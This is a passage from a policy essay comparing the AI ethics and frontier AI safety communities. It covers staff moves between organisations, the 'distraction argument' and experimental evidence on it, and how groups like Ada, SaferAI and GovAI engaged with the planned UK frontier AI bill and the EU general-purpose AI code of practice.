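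Career moves would help most with disagreements that rest on misunderstandings. If AI ethics researchers believe that everyone in AI safety weighs risks by counting trillions of future people, they would learn otherwise within a few months at SaferAI. A former SaferAI employee at AlgorithmWatch could learn just as quickly that its staff take biological weapons seriously. But changing jobs wouldn't settle how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe against an injustice that is certain to happen, because well-informed people disagree about that too. It might even sharpen that disagreement by removing the misunderstandings that had obscured it.

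A better test would follow people over time. GovAI, for example, could ask fellowship applicants about their views when they apply and again two years later. If those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out started with similar views and then diverged, the fellowship or the jobs it led to would be the likely cause. The survey would need to include people who had since left the field, and applicants would have to trust that their answers wouldn't affect their applications. Ada or AlgorithmWatch would struggle to run the same test alone because they hire too few people.

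### The distraction argument

The most common complaint from people in AI ethics is that focusing on extreme risks diverts talent, money and political attention from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They pair it with the other side's objection that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Each complaint could discourage someone from moving between the fields, since it implies that the other field's work is a poor use of a career.

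Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

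This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one kind of danger. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, who have to divide a fixed budget and limited time. Years of coverage might also have a different effect from reading a headline.

At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, civil society groups and experts from Britain and America signed a statement asking governments to prioritise regulating well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Post-Summit civil society communique*, 2023). Fifteen months later, the British government was planning a law on frontier models. The minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that existing regulators and a data bill already covered other uses of AI, which left frontier models as the unregulated area (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

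If Vallance was right about the other regulators, the plan filled a gap without distracting from anything else. But in June 2026 a speaker in the Lords quoted Ada as calling the government's approach chronically insufficient and out of step with public attitudes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker was still asking for an AI bill covering every sector.

Frontier-risk organisations had not got the law they wanted either, despite years of official interest in frontier AI. Spending fits the distraction argument better, because the government created AISI with £66 million a year and later took bias out of its remit. But it is hard to know whether ministers would have spent the money on discrimination if nobody had warned them about catastrophe, or whether they might have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

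### Cooperation without staff moves

Organisations could disagree less, or at least work together more, without exchanging any staff. One apparent example is "The Frontier AI Bill and…?", a briefing on the planned British law. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* lists it as joint work with Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. The briefing's title suggests that the three organisations wanted the government to go beyond frontier models.

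None of the three is a frontier-risk organisation, so the briefing is not an example of cooperation between the two fields. At most it shows that a harms-focused organisation and its allies were willing to engage with a bill about frontier AI.

In January 2024, GovAI and Demos held a roundtable on Britain's AI strategy with people from government, industry and civil society. Elizabeth Seger, who has worked for both organisations, compiled the background paper (GovAI and Demos, 2024). Demos is neither an AI ethics organisation nor a frontier-risk one. If anything, this case suggests that a career move can make cooperation easier, although the two organisations might have met without her.

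The two sides' requests for the British law overlapped more than either event would suggest. In early 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted a clearer route to legislation on highly capable general-purpose systems. It asked for deadlines for the government to publish its thinking and for companies, academics and civil society to give theirs. In August 2025 Ada proposed five tests for the bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Ada also wanted the sector to meet standards like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

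Ada and the Centre both wanted law instead of voluntary promises, though they would probably have disagreed about which systems it should cover. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* was more cautious, saying that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary but that people still disagreed about the timing. A joint campaign for a firm timetable could have suited both Ada and the Centre, since neither could get its preferred rules without a bill.

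The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example of the two fields working together. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. In an interview with the European AI & Society Fund, probably from early 2024, Connor Dunlop of Ada doubted that a voluntary code led by industry would hold companies to account. He wanted all the relevant groups to help draft the code and the EU to make it binding through further legislation. He also argued that the EU's AI Office needed funding comparable to that of regulators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

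Ada and SaferAI shared the first of these aims, and at their Brussels workshop they pressed for civil society to have a role. This goal was easy to share because anyone left out of the drafting would have lost the chance to argue for their own priorities.

The European Commission published the final code in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, and around a thousand participants, including civil society groups, could comment on the drafts. To that extent Ada and SaferAI got what they wanted, but the workshop may have made little difference because the AI Act already allowed civil society to support the process.

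Ada did not get a binding code. Companies can choose whether to sign, although the duties in the AI Act apply to them either way. The chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models and names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

The first three are standard subjects of AI safety, and both fields work on manipulation. Companies also have to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but the main list has no separate entry for discrimination. Ada and SaferAI had worked together to get civil society included in the drafting, and the resulting list was much closer to SaferAI's concerns than to Ada's.
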